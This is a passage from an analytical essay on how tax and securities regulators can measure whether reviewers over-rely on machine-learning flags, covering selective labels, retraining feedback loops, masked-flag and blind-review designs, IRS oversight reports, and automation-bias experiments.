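A common statistical remedy is to give more weight to investigated cases that resemble the uninvestigated ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything the experts saw. If examiners never investigate a certain kind of filing, there are no cases of that kind to reweight. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest filling the gap with experts' judgements where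 these consistently agree. That is risky when measuring reliance, because reviewers who all defer to the same model will also agree with one another.

Results from a real IRS caseload are hard to interpret for these reasons. The IRS used a machine learning model, followed by expert screening, to choose 82 returns from the largest US partnerships. According to *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), a report by the US Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA, the IRS had closed 36 of these cases by the end of 2025, 33 of them with no change to the return. On the face of it, the experts had upheld many wrong flags.

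But 43 examinations were still open, and IRS managers told TIGTA that examinations resulting in no change tend to close sooner (*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results*, 2025). If all 43 ended in an adjustment, the share with no change would fall from 92% to 42%. A no-change result also doesn't prove that a return was sound. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) found that about 80% of earlier audits of large partnerships had changed nothing, and said that the IRS might be choosing the wrong returns or might not know how to find the problems in the right ones. The records can't show whether the model, the experts who screened its flags or the examiners were at fault.

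### Flags that confirm themselves

Some agencies may record the reviewer's decision as the truth and retrain the model on it. When the reviewer in the example caseload upholds all 500 flags, the records show 500 problems, 360 of which are not real, and no problems among the unflagged filings. Measured against these records, the model has 100% precision and 100% recall.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated retraining a model on records that its own errors had altered. They used intensive care records to train a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. In their scenario, doctors who believe a false prediction of death move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the false alarm enters the records as a correct prediction. A model retrained on such records year after year can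 get worse while its measured performance stays level or improves. A silent trial, in which the model runs without anyone seeing its output, can't reveal this, because nobody acts on the errors.

Adam and colleagues mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm corrupts a label. They also tested a version in which only half did, as might happen if people corrected the other half at random. That model deteriorated less than one whose threshold was set to produce half as many false alarms. This suggests that a reviewer who independently catches half the false flags limits the next model's deterioration more than a stricter threshold that leaves the same number of false labels.

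The choice of whom to investigate can also reinforce itself, even if every investigation reaches the right answer. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) shows this with a mathematical model of a system that decides where to send police officers. The crimes officers discover update the system, so it keeps sending them back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Tips and complaints would presumably do the same for a financial regulator.

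Acting on a correct flag can distort the records in the other direction. Suppose a flag prompts a supervisor to phone a firm, and the firm corrects its filing before anyone examines it. The records then show a sound filing with a false flag, and a model retrained on them learns not to flag the pattern. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) found that updating a risk score that already drives interventions miscalibrates it, so its predicted risks no longer match the real ones. Retraining without the outcomes that the model may have influenced could help, as *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests for hospital models.

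Over-reliance may also make it harder to notice that a model has deteriorated. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who ignored a model's predictions, followed them in proportion to the predicted risk, or treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. More trust substantially delayed the monitoring alarm in one scenario, but in another it made little difference and may even have made the alarm sound earlier. The effect therefore depends on which patients' risks have changed.

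### What the IRS monitors

TIGTA's May 2025 report examined three IRS models. One picks out suspicious items on individual tax returns, another scores the returns of corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, and the third is the large partnership model. The models look mainly for entries that don't fit the rest of a return or other taxpayers' returns, and they don't depend on the results of past examinations. As a result, they don't learn a passive reviewer's mistakes, but they also can't learn from an examiner who proves a flag wrong.

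The inspectors found that the IRS did not always use examination results to improve the models, although it had the data to do so. It also lacked adequate processes for checking whether the models worked better than the methods they had replaced. The division that ran the corporate model had no specific data on the results of the examinations the model had led to. The IRS had done most of its testing before deployment. It had compared the individual-return model with manual screening in a controlled trial, but it had tested the corporate model only on past examination results and had not piloted the partnership model.

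A pilot of a fourth model, which would choose whole individual returns for examination, suggested that it would bring in more tax per hour of examination but also lead to more examinations that changed nothing. An agency would adopt the model if it judged it by revenue, but might not if it wanted to spare honest taxpayers. IRS managers had not decided whether to deploy it.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine its models, combine several algorithms where appropriate, and write a plan for measuring performance. The IRS agreed to all three, but said it had already combined algorithms and that the other two depended on staffing and new Treasury guidance. A federal list of TIGTA's recommendations shows all three as open. The staffing condition may matter a good deal, because the IRS research group told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least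 part of the time. In February 2026, officials told GAO they were still assembling the data to evaluate the partnership model and hoped to update their models by the end of September.

Examination results cover only the returns that the models and reviewers chose, so retraining on those results alone could start the loop that Ensign and Friedler describe. The IRS also planned to use feedback from the experts who screened the partnership model's selections. That feedback is useful only to the extent that the experts formed their judgements independently of the model.

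### Logs and second readers

The easiest way to learn more is to record what reviewers do before they decide. The IRS's individual-return model gives each examiner three suggested issues, and the examiner and manager can drop or add issues. TIGTA proposed comparing the suggested issues with those that examiners pursued, and checking which ones led to an adjustment. An examiner who adds no issues across 200 returns may have excellent suggestions or may not be looking beyond them. If colleagues with similar returns often add productive issues, the examiner is probably not looking beyond the suggestions.

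Timing how long a file is open adds some evidence, but the reviewer may not be reading it, and reviewers who know about the timer may leave files open. A log of which documents she opened, with a reason for her decision that does not just repeat the flag, is harder to fake. Using either kind of log means assuming that recorded activity reflects attention. The logs can show that she had little chance to form her own judgement, but not what she would have decided without the flag.

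Blind second review comes closer to that. The agency draws a random sample of decided cases and gives them to another reviewer, who sees neither the flag nor the first decision. This assumes that the second reviewer's judgement approximates what the first reviewer would have thought without the flag. But reviewers differ even without a model. IRS managers told TIGTA that different employees had reached different outcomes when they screened the same pool of returns by hand.

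The agency therefore needs to know how often two blind reviewers disagree. If they disagree on 20% of filings, and a reviewer who saw the flag disagrees with a blind one on 30%, the flag probably accounts for the extra 10 percentage points. It may have misled her or helped her, and the agency could find out which only by fully examining the disputed filings.

Second reviews also take time, and a legal deadline may not leave enough of it. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained discrepancies. It planned for two agents to review each reply at the same time, but it lacked the staff, so they worked one after the other. In April 2024 the IRS decided to examine none of the partnerships, including the 163 that hadn't replied and the 182 whose replies it had rejected, because it had higher priorities and the deadline was approaching. TIGTA concluded that the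 duplicate review had used up valuable time. The review wasn't blind, since the second agent's job was to agree or disagree with the first one's decision, but a blind review would have taken just as long. Reviewing a sample in parallel with the ordinary work avoids most of the delay.

### Masked flags

To mask flags, the agency randomly selects some flagged filings and gives them to reviewers without their flags. The difference in uphold rates between masked and unmasked filings shows how much the flag itself affects decisions, as in the with-and-without test of seeded cases.

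The reviewer must not be able to guess which filings have hidden flags. At the IRS, the experts who screen corporate returns don't see the model's scores, but they can still infer the flag if they know that the model chose the returns. The agency has to mix in filings that the model did not flag. It should also tell reviewers that some flags are hidden, so that they don't assume the model cleared an unmarked filing.

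Suppose the agency masks 100 of the 500 flags in the example caseload and leaves 400 visible. The margin of error for the difference in uphold rates, at the usual 95% confidence level, is at most:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.25 ÷ 400) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points either way

If reviewers uphold 45% of the visible flags and 30% of the masked ones, the difference is 15 points, but the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 5 and 25. Masking half the flags would narrow the margin only to about 9 points. For a margin of 5 points the agency would need about 1,500 flagged filings, three times the caseload, with half of them masked. (These figures treat every decision as independent. If a few reviewers make all the decisions, the agency should mask some of each reviewer's flags, or differences between people will blur the result.)

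A difference of zero would be a bad sign, since a good flag should change some decisions. If the agency mixed the 100 masked filings with 300 randomly chosen unflagged ones, about 30 of the 400 would have problems. An unmarked filing would therefore have a 7.5% chance of having a problem, compared with 28% for a filing with a visible flag.

To tell whether the flags' influence is helpful or harmful, the agency has to examine the filings fully, including those that reviewers dismissed. It can then compare uphold rates for masked and visible flags on the sound filings alone, where any increase due to seeing the flag is an increase in commission errors. About 72 masked and 288 visible flags would be on sound filings, which gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points. For bad filings, with 28 masked and 112 visible flags, the margin would be 21 points, too wide to detect anything but a large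 effect.

A flag can affect a reviewer's decision apart from the information it carries. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that the recommendation protected judges' reputations if a released defendant committed a violent offence. A reviewer may likewise uphold a doubtful flag because dismissing it would be harder to defend later. Masking the flag removes both the information and this pressure, so it measures their combined effect.

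Masking the flag does less harm than leaving a flagged case unreviewed, because someone still reads the filing, but the reviewer may clear a bad filing that she would have caught with the flag. The agency can avoid most of this risk by showing her the flag after she records her decision and letting her revise the decision before anyone acts on it.

### Filings the model passed over

These methods can find problems in filings that the model didn't flag only if reviewers read some of those filings. Reading a random sample is the simplest way to estimate how many problems the model missed, and it catches kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to look for.

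Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 9,500 unflagged filings closely and find no problems. The model may still have missed some. If a share *p* of the filings were bad, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on *p* is therefore about 1%, or about 95 missed problems. If the agency knows that 140 of its flags were correct, it can be 95% confident that the model's recall is at least about 60%.

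The example caseload contains 60 missed problems. A sample of 300 would usually include one or two of them, but about 15% of the time it would include none. If it included two, the estimate would be 63 missed problems, with a plausible range of about 8 to 230, which corresponds to a recall between 38% and 95%. A sample of this size is large enough to rule out a disastrous model but too small to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

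The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that a close reading reveals every problem. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the problems they come across, finding none in 300 is compatible with about 135 missed problems. Reviewers may also read less carefully if they know that the model did not flag a filing, which is a reason to put the sample in the same queue as the masked flags.

When the IRS first tested its partnership models, it asked experts to assess only returns that the models had marked as potentially risky. Officials told GAO that random samples of the whole population would have been very costly. Such a test can show whether experts agree with the flags, but not which risky returns the models miss. GAO also found a specific reason to expect misses. One of the models searched for outliers, but research the IRS had cited suggested that partnerships copy the tax avoidance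 of similar partnerships. Where many of them do so, the offenders look normal.

The IRS later had experts review a random sample of 51 returns in which the partnership model had found no risk, along with 170 in which it had found some. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, without reporting how many problems the experts found. Even if they had found none among the 51, the true rate of problems in such returns could have been as high as 5.7%.

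An agency should also check that the filings it counts as unflagged were processed by the model. The IRS ran the partnership model only once for tax year 2021, and TIGTA found that this automatically excluded 2,204 returns filed after February 2023. If one of those returns had a problem, it would have been missed because of the run schedule rather than a wrong prediction.

The IRS examines returns at random on a larger scale through its National Research Program, which uses a statistically representative sample to measure how well taxpayers comply. A pilot has begun to use AI to choose the returns. The estimates can still be valid if the agency records each return's chance of selection and weights the results to match. However, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, the IRS had not finished documenting several elements of the selection models.

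### Leaving some flags alone

In a more drastic experiment, the agency takes no action on a random share of flagged cases and tracks the outcomes. This shows what happens without intervention and supplies training data that intervention has not altered. The experiment works best where problems surface without an investigation, as when an adviser's fraud collapses and clients complain. Unpaid tax may never come to light unless someone looks for it, so a tax authority learns very little when a return it left alone causes no trouble. The method assumes that, apart from any effect of the action itself, problems are equally likely to surface whether or not the agency acts.

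If the agency withheld 50 of the 500 flags in the example, it would leave about 14 real problems unaddressed. For a securities regulator, this could mean leaving clients with an adviser it already had reason to suspect. Any statutory duty to act would rule out the experiment, and even an agency with discretion has to treat people fairly. IRS policy is to select enough returns from every class to assure all taxpayers of equitable consideration. When the IRS dropped the partnerships that had ignored its letters or given inadequate replies, TIGTA called this a fairness issue and a burden on those that might have spent time and money answering.

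Postponing action instead of withholding it can also be unsafe. The IRS generally has three years from filing to examine a return and usually avoids starting an examination with less than 12 months left, so a case held back for two years may never be examined. The experiment is easier to defend if the agency selects cases at random only from less serious flags with similar scores, when it lacks the staff to examine them all, because some of those cases would have gone without action anyway.

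Where a lottery isn't possible, it can sometimes help to compare filings just above and just below the model's threshold instead. Suppose the model scores filings from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 70 or more. A filing that scores 70 is probably much like one that scores 69, but only the first has a flag. If reviewers uphold 40% of 60 filings just above the threshold and 15% of 60 just below it, the flag seems to have raised the uphold rate by 25 percentage points, give or take 15.

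This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, takes little extra work if reviewers already read filings on both sides of the threshold. Otherwise the agency must also send them filings that scored just below it. The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the threshold, such as the reviewer's seniority or the time allowed, and nobody has adjusted scores to push particular filings over it. The result applies only to borderline filings, where flags are least reliable.

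A jump at the threshold can occur even if reviewers are unbiased. Reviewers who see only "flagged" or "not flagged" can't know that a filing barely qualified, so they reasonably give it the weight of an average flag. The agency could rule out this explanation by showing them the score. If the jump persists when they can see that one filing scored 70 and the other 69, they are responding to the label itself.

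### What records alone can recover

Even without an experiment, an agency's records may be useful if several reviewers receive similar cases and decide them differently. Economists have developed methods that use such differences, mostly with bail judges. A bail court's records have the same gap as a regulator's, since the court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases him.

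*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced a method called contraction. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 flagged filings, assigned at random. The first sends 60 for examination, and 25 are bad. The second sends 40, and 18 are bad. The analyst takes the first reviewer's 60 filings and drops the 20 that the model ranks as least risky. If 23 of the remaining 40 are bad, selecting by the model's ranking has yielded five more bad filings than the second reviewer found with the same number of examinations. The analyst doesn't have to guess the outcome of any unexamined case. But part of that gain comes from the first reviewer, who had already excluded 40 filings using her own knowledge.

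Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that a key problem was judges treating noise as signal. An agency could apply the idea to a reviewer's overrides. If a simple model of her usual habits chooses which flags to dismiss better than she does, her departures from those habits are probably making her decisions worse.

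A reviewer who dismisses many correct flags might defend herself by saying that she puts great weight on avoiding needless examinations, or that she knew something that isn't in the file. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) worked out when records can show that a decision-maker is making systematic mistakes, even though researchers can't observe her preferences or private information.

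As a simplified example, suppose a large agency randomly assigns its reviewers flagged filings and unflagged ones that drew complaints. One reviewer sends 90 of her 100 flagged filings for examination, and 27 of those 90, or 30%, are bad. She sends only 20 of her 100 complaint cases, and 12 are bad. A colleague sends 70 of his 100 complaint cases, and 45 are bad. Because assignment was random, her complaint cases should also have included at least about 45 bad ones, so at least about 33 of the 80 she dismissed, or 41%, were bad.

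If the reviewer sends for examination every filing whose risk exceeds some cut-off, that cut-off can't be higher than 30%, the average risk of the flagged filings she sent. Yet she dismissed complaint cases with an average risk of at least 41%, which implies a cut-off at least that high. Private information couldn't justify both choices. Nor could her view of how harmful each kind of error is, provided that errors are equally harmful in flagged and complaint cases. She is therefore giving flags too much weight compared with complaints, unless the gap is due to chance. That is possible with so few cases, so a real test needs far more.

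Rambachan applied his test to bail decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. These were mistakes in how judges used information about defendants, and an algorithm did not necessarily cause them. The test can detect systematic mistakes in a reviewer's predictions, but attributing them to the flag requires a comparison like the one above, in which the flag distinguishes the two groups.

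Records can also reveal under-reliance. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose their overrides no better than at random. An agency with enough records could use a similar analysis of its reviewers to find the few whose dismissals it should trust.

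All these methods need strong assumptions to give precise answers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) found that the conditions for calculating a model's exact error rate from differences between decision-makers are too strong for many uses. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reached a similar result for comparisons between people and algorithms. If the decision-maker has information that the model lacks, the records give only a range of possible answers. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that investigated and uninvestigated cases with the same recorded features are equally likely to be bad, and that every kind of case had some chance of investigation. Unflagged filings usually fail the second condition, because most agencies investigate them only after a complaint.

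## What experiments show about when people over-rely on decision aids

Most of the evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments in which people watched instruments, read images or made diagnoses with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Hardly any of these experiments involved tax returns or securities filings, but they show which conditions lead people to rely too much on an aid or to ignore it. Most of these conditions have a counterpart in the review of flagged filings.

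### The student experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computerized monitoring aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives more detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, which happened 100 times over eight flights. For half the students, the aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

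The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's report also gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average implies 59%.) On six other occasions, the aid made a wrong recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

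Over all 100 events, students with the aid made 88.7 correct responses and those without it made 83.7, because the aid helped with the 88 events it got right. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but that holds only for the twelve events the aid got wrong. On those twelve, the aided students went wrong about half the time and the unaided ones almost never did. An agency deciding whether to use such an aid would care most about the total, but it would look at the twelve to decide how people should work with the aid.

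The aided students were no better at tracking with the joystick than the other group, and they found the work just as difficult. If they left the gauges to the computer so that they could concentrate on the joystick, neither result shows that it helped.

### Why people follow a wrong cue

Skitka and her colleagues thought that people use the automated cue instead of searching for information. Checking takes effort and the aid is usually right, so people act on the cue without looking at the gauge. Another explanation is complacency, in which people pay less attention to an aid that has worked well. A third is that people feel they share responsibility with the machine and try less hard, as members of a group often do. Other researchers attribute the errors to overtrust, meaning that people think the aid is better than it is.

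That simple kind of overtrust doesn't fit the student data well. The aid announced 94% of events, but students estimated afterwards that it had announced only 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its recommendations by about as much. They believed roughly one recommendation in five was wrong, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. But when Skitka compared students with one another, those with higher estimates of how often the aid gave bad recommendations made fewer errors of both kinds.

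Skitka tested whether people fail to look at contrary evidence or look at it and discount it by showing them the evidence directly. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with an engine on fire. The computer indicated that one engine was on fire and the gauges indicated the other. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the two sources. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students showed no significant preference when the two sources were equally reliable, and otherwise most chose the more reliable one. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01.

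Skitka concluded that commission errors come from a failure to search. The questionnaire's aircraft scenario was modelled on a simulator study. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts that 75% of pilots in that study shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% using a traditional checklist. But a questionnaire that states the reliability of each source and imposes no other work removes most of the reasons for deferring to a computer. Although the students' average score was zero, their scores in the aircraft scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some leaned towards the computer and others leaned away from it by about as much.

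Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that attention is central to both. They discussed people who followed an aid even after opening the display that contradicted it. These people may have given the display too little weight, or they may have looked at it without taking it in. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish weak automation bias, in which someone follows a cue without consulting evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which someone follows the cue after seeing the evidence. A log of the documents a reviewer opened would reveal only the weak kind.

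There is less evidence on shared responsibility. In the student experiment, those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with correlations of about 0.4 for omission errors and 0.6 or more for commission errors. But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about. Experiments that change how responsible people feel are better evidence. *Check the box!*, an article on hiring software, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

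Skitka also tested whether a second person would help by having 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals, possibly because each member left some of the watching to the other. At a regulator or tax authority, where several people may handle the same flag in turn, the same habit would produce commission errors because each person would uphold a doubtful flag, believing someone else would check it properly.

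Reviewers can make omission errors without reducing their effort. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that failures with alerting tools may result from complicated reasoning under uncertainty, although complacency often seems the natural explanation. For example, a reviewer who reads an ambiguous filing carefully may take the lack of a flag as a reason to resolve the doubt in the firm's favour. Telling her to pay more attention would not help because she is already reading carefully.

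### How reliable the aid is

People have more reason to watch an aid that fails often than one that rarely fails. The pattern of failures also matters. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), one of the main sources for the 2010 review, people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low.

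When a decision aid is accurate at first, people can come to over-rely on it later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. More experienced readers were less affected but still did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. An agency may cause the same over-reliance if it introduces a model by showing reviewers its most successful flags.

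An aid can be so unreliable that people do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies of diagnostic aids and put the threshold at a reliability of about 70%. This figure is hard to apply to filings because a single reliability score combines the accuracy of the flags with the accuracy of the decisions not to flag, and a reviewer needs to know each separately. The model in the example caseload classifies 95.8% of filings correctly, far above the threshold, but only 28% of its flags are right. A reviewer told only the first figure will expect nearly every flag to be right, which leads to commission errors. Of the filings it doesn't flag, 99.4% are sound, and long experience of such filings leads to omission errors.

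### Workload, time pressure and the cost of checking

Over-reliance is not limited to people doing several things at once, though for years researchers thought it was mainly a problem for them. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In the 1993 engine experiment, people who only had to monitor the display noticed nearly all the failures. A reviewer who works on one filing at a time may be less safe than these results suggest.

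In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and rated how hard it was in each to verify the aid's output. They found that automation bias also appeared in single tasks, typically when people were making a diagnosis instead of monitoring a display and when the aid's output was complicated to check. Reviewing a flagged filing is this kind of task. To check whether an adviser's stated assets are genuine, the reviewer may have to request custodian records and reconcile them, which could take days, whereas Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge.

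However, the comparison is between studies that differ in many other ways, and an experiment by the same research group did not support it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes wrong. The students accepted false alerts in roughly half to two-thirds of cases, and they missed more prescribing errors when the system failed to warn them than when they had no system at all. Neither more complex cases nor interruptions affected the bias. Perhaps even the simple cases took enough checking to discourage the students, so making them harder would add little.

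The evidence that time pressure increases over-reliance is weak too. The countdown in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment did not increase the number of harmful switches, though there were too few switches to rule out an effect. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload fall outside automation bias, since the operator had no real opportunity to do better. An agency that gives reviewers ten minutes for a filing that needs three hours will see many commission errors, and it should consider the schedule as the cause before it questions the reviewers' judgement.

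Checking is also much more valuable for flagged filings than for unflagged ones. In the example, a perfect check would overturn the model's verdict on 72% of flagged filings but only 0.6% of unflagged ones. Reluctance to check is therefore harmful for flagged filings and mostly reasonable for unflagged ones. Over-reliance caused by slow checking should appear mainly as commission errors, unless the agency rewards reviewers for closing cases quickly. In that case, the easiest response to a flag that is hard to verify may be to dismiss it, and slow checking would produce under-reliance.

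### Rare problems and late feedback

Even without an aid, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments indicated that most of the increase came from a shift in criterion, meaning that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before reporting a target.

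Some shift of that kind is right when problems are rare, but it becomes a mistake when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. In the example caseload, the effect should be strongest among unflagged filings. A reviewer who reads a random sample of them will probably make omission errors by missing some of the few problems there. Flagging counteracts the effect among flagged filings, because more than a quarter of them contain a problem and the reviewer has no reason to stop expecting one.

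Laboratory participants often learn within seconds whether they were right, but reviewers of filings may wait a year or more for an examiner's findings, and for most decisions they never get any feedback. The students in Skitka's experiment got no feedback after their practice runs, and after 100 events they still underestimated the aid's reliability by about 12 percentage points. A reviewer has even less chance of working out a flag's precision from experience alone.

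The feedback reviewers get is also lopsided. When examiners find nothing wrong at a flagged firm, the reviewer may hear about it and learn that the flag was false. Because of selective labels, she seldom learns of problems the model missed or good flags she dismissed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion showing that people who have seen an algorithm err discount its advice even when it outperforms human judgement. They also note that studies that explain automation bias by overtrust rarely mention this opposite tendency. These findings suggest that a reviewer's confidence in flags will fall over the years while her confidence in unflagged filings stays high. She would then under-rely on the flags and make omission errors in the rest of the caseload.

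### False alarms and misses

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which they use in a narrower sense than usual to mean taking no action when there is no alarm. An ideal reviewer's compliance would depend only on how often flagged filings are bad, and her reliance only on how often unflagged filings are sound. More false alarms would make her slower to act on a flag but no more inclined to search unflagged filings for problems.

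Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if its value left a safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids made only false alarms and the other only misses. The students knew which kind of error their aid made, and the screen showed them after each trial whether they had responded correctly.

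| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid | Model in the example caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 60% | 95.8% |
| Alarms or flags that were right | 40 of 72 (56%) | 8 of 8 | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| Cases without one that were sound | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 (56%) | 9,440 of 9,500 (99.4%) |
| True alarms that people accepted | 93% | 100% | |
| False alarms that people accepted | 35% | | |
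| The aid's misses that people also missed | | 5% | |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures less well (sensitivity, d′, of 2.04) than those with the miss-prone aid (2.61) or no aid (3.03). Because their aid never missed a failure, they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet they tracked the target worse in the periods without alarms than people with a perfect aid did, evidently because they were still checking the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had recorded pilots' eye movements in a similar experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew those pilots' gaze to the raw data and away from their other tasks. False alarms thus seem to weaken both compliance and reliance, while misses weaken only reliance. With about eight students in each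 group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The rate at which these students accepted true alarms showed little sign of a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. It was 93%, against 96% with the perfect aid. The larger change was that they accepted 35% of the false alarms, whereas someone with the unaided group's sensitivity and no bias towards either answer would wrongly report a failure about 6% of the time. The students made many commission errors even though nearly half of the aid's alarms were wrong and they knew it was prone to false alarms.

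The cry-wolf effect is much clearer in an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), who exposed students to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms that were true, which is called probability matching. Suppose a reviewer did this with flags that are right 28% of the time, and chose which ones to uphold without reading the filings. She would uphold 28% of both the 140 correct flags and the 360 false ones, making about 39 good referrals and 101 bad ones. She would miss nearly three-quarters of the problems the model had found, and her referrals would be right no more often than the flags she received.

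The ease of checking probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Dixon and colleagues' students could read the gauge and decide whether an alarm was true. False flags on filings should therefore do the most damage where verification is slow and reviewers habitually dismiss flags on sight. Where reviewers do open the file, the greater danger may be that they trust the flag too much.

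Misses have a different effect. Students using Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, while Skitka's students overlooked 41%. Dixon and colleagues' aid missed 32 of 40 failures, so the students could not safely rely on it, whereas Skitka's missed only 6 events in 100. The model in the example misses 30% of the real problems, but a reviewer encounters a miss only about once in 158 unflagged filings. The model will therefore seem to her at least as dependable as Skitka's aid, and omission errors are likely.

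### The pooled evidence

Individual experiments show large effects partly because researchers design them to. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on health care, and found a smaller effect when they pooled some of those that compared clinicians with and without decision support. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a plausible range of 11% to 44%. If clinicians would make errors in 20% of cases unaided, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. Skitka's aided students, by contrast, missed unannounced events more than thirteen times as often as unaided ones, but the unaided students missed almost none, so even a small increase would produce a large ratio. Clinicians working alone already make a fair number of errors on hard cases, as reviewers of filings presumably do. Goddard (2012), in her doctoral thesis,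 *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, adds that such systems tend to improve practitioners' performance overall, and that research had paid little attention to what happens when their output is inaccurate.

The largest synthesis of work on screening and classification addresses a different question: whether people and AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), so the average aided person outperformed about 74% of unaided people. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 for decisions between fixed options.

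The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. The combination produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people outperformed the AI, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

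The loss of 0.54 suggests that people relied on the AI too little, although the finding is often cited as evidence of over-reliance. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so where the result was worse than the AI's, people must have overridden the AI wrongly more often than rightly.

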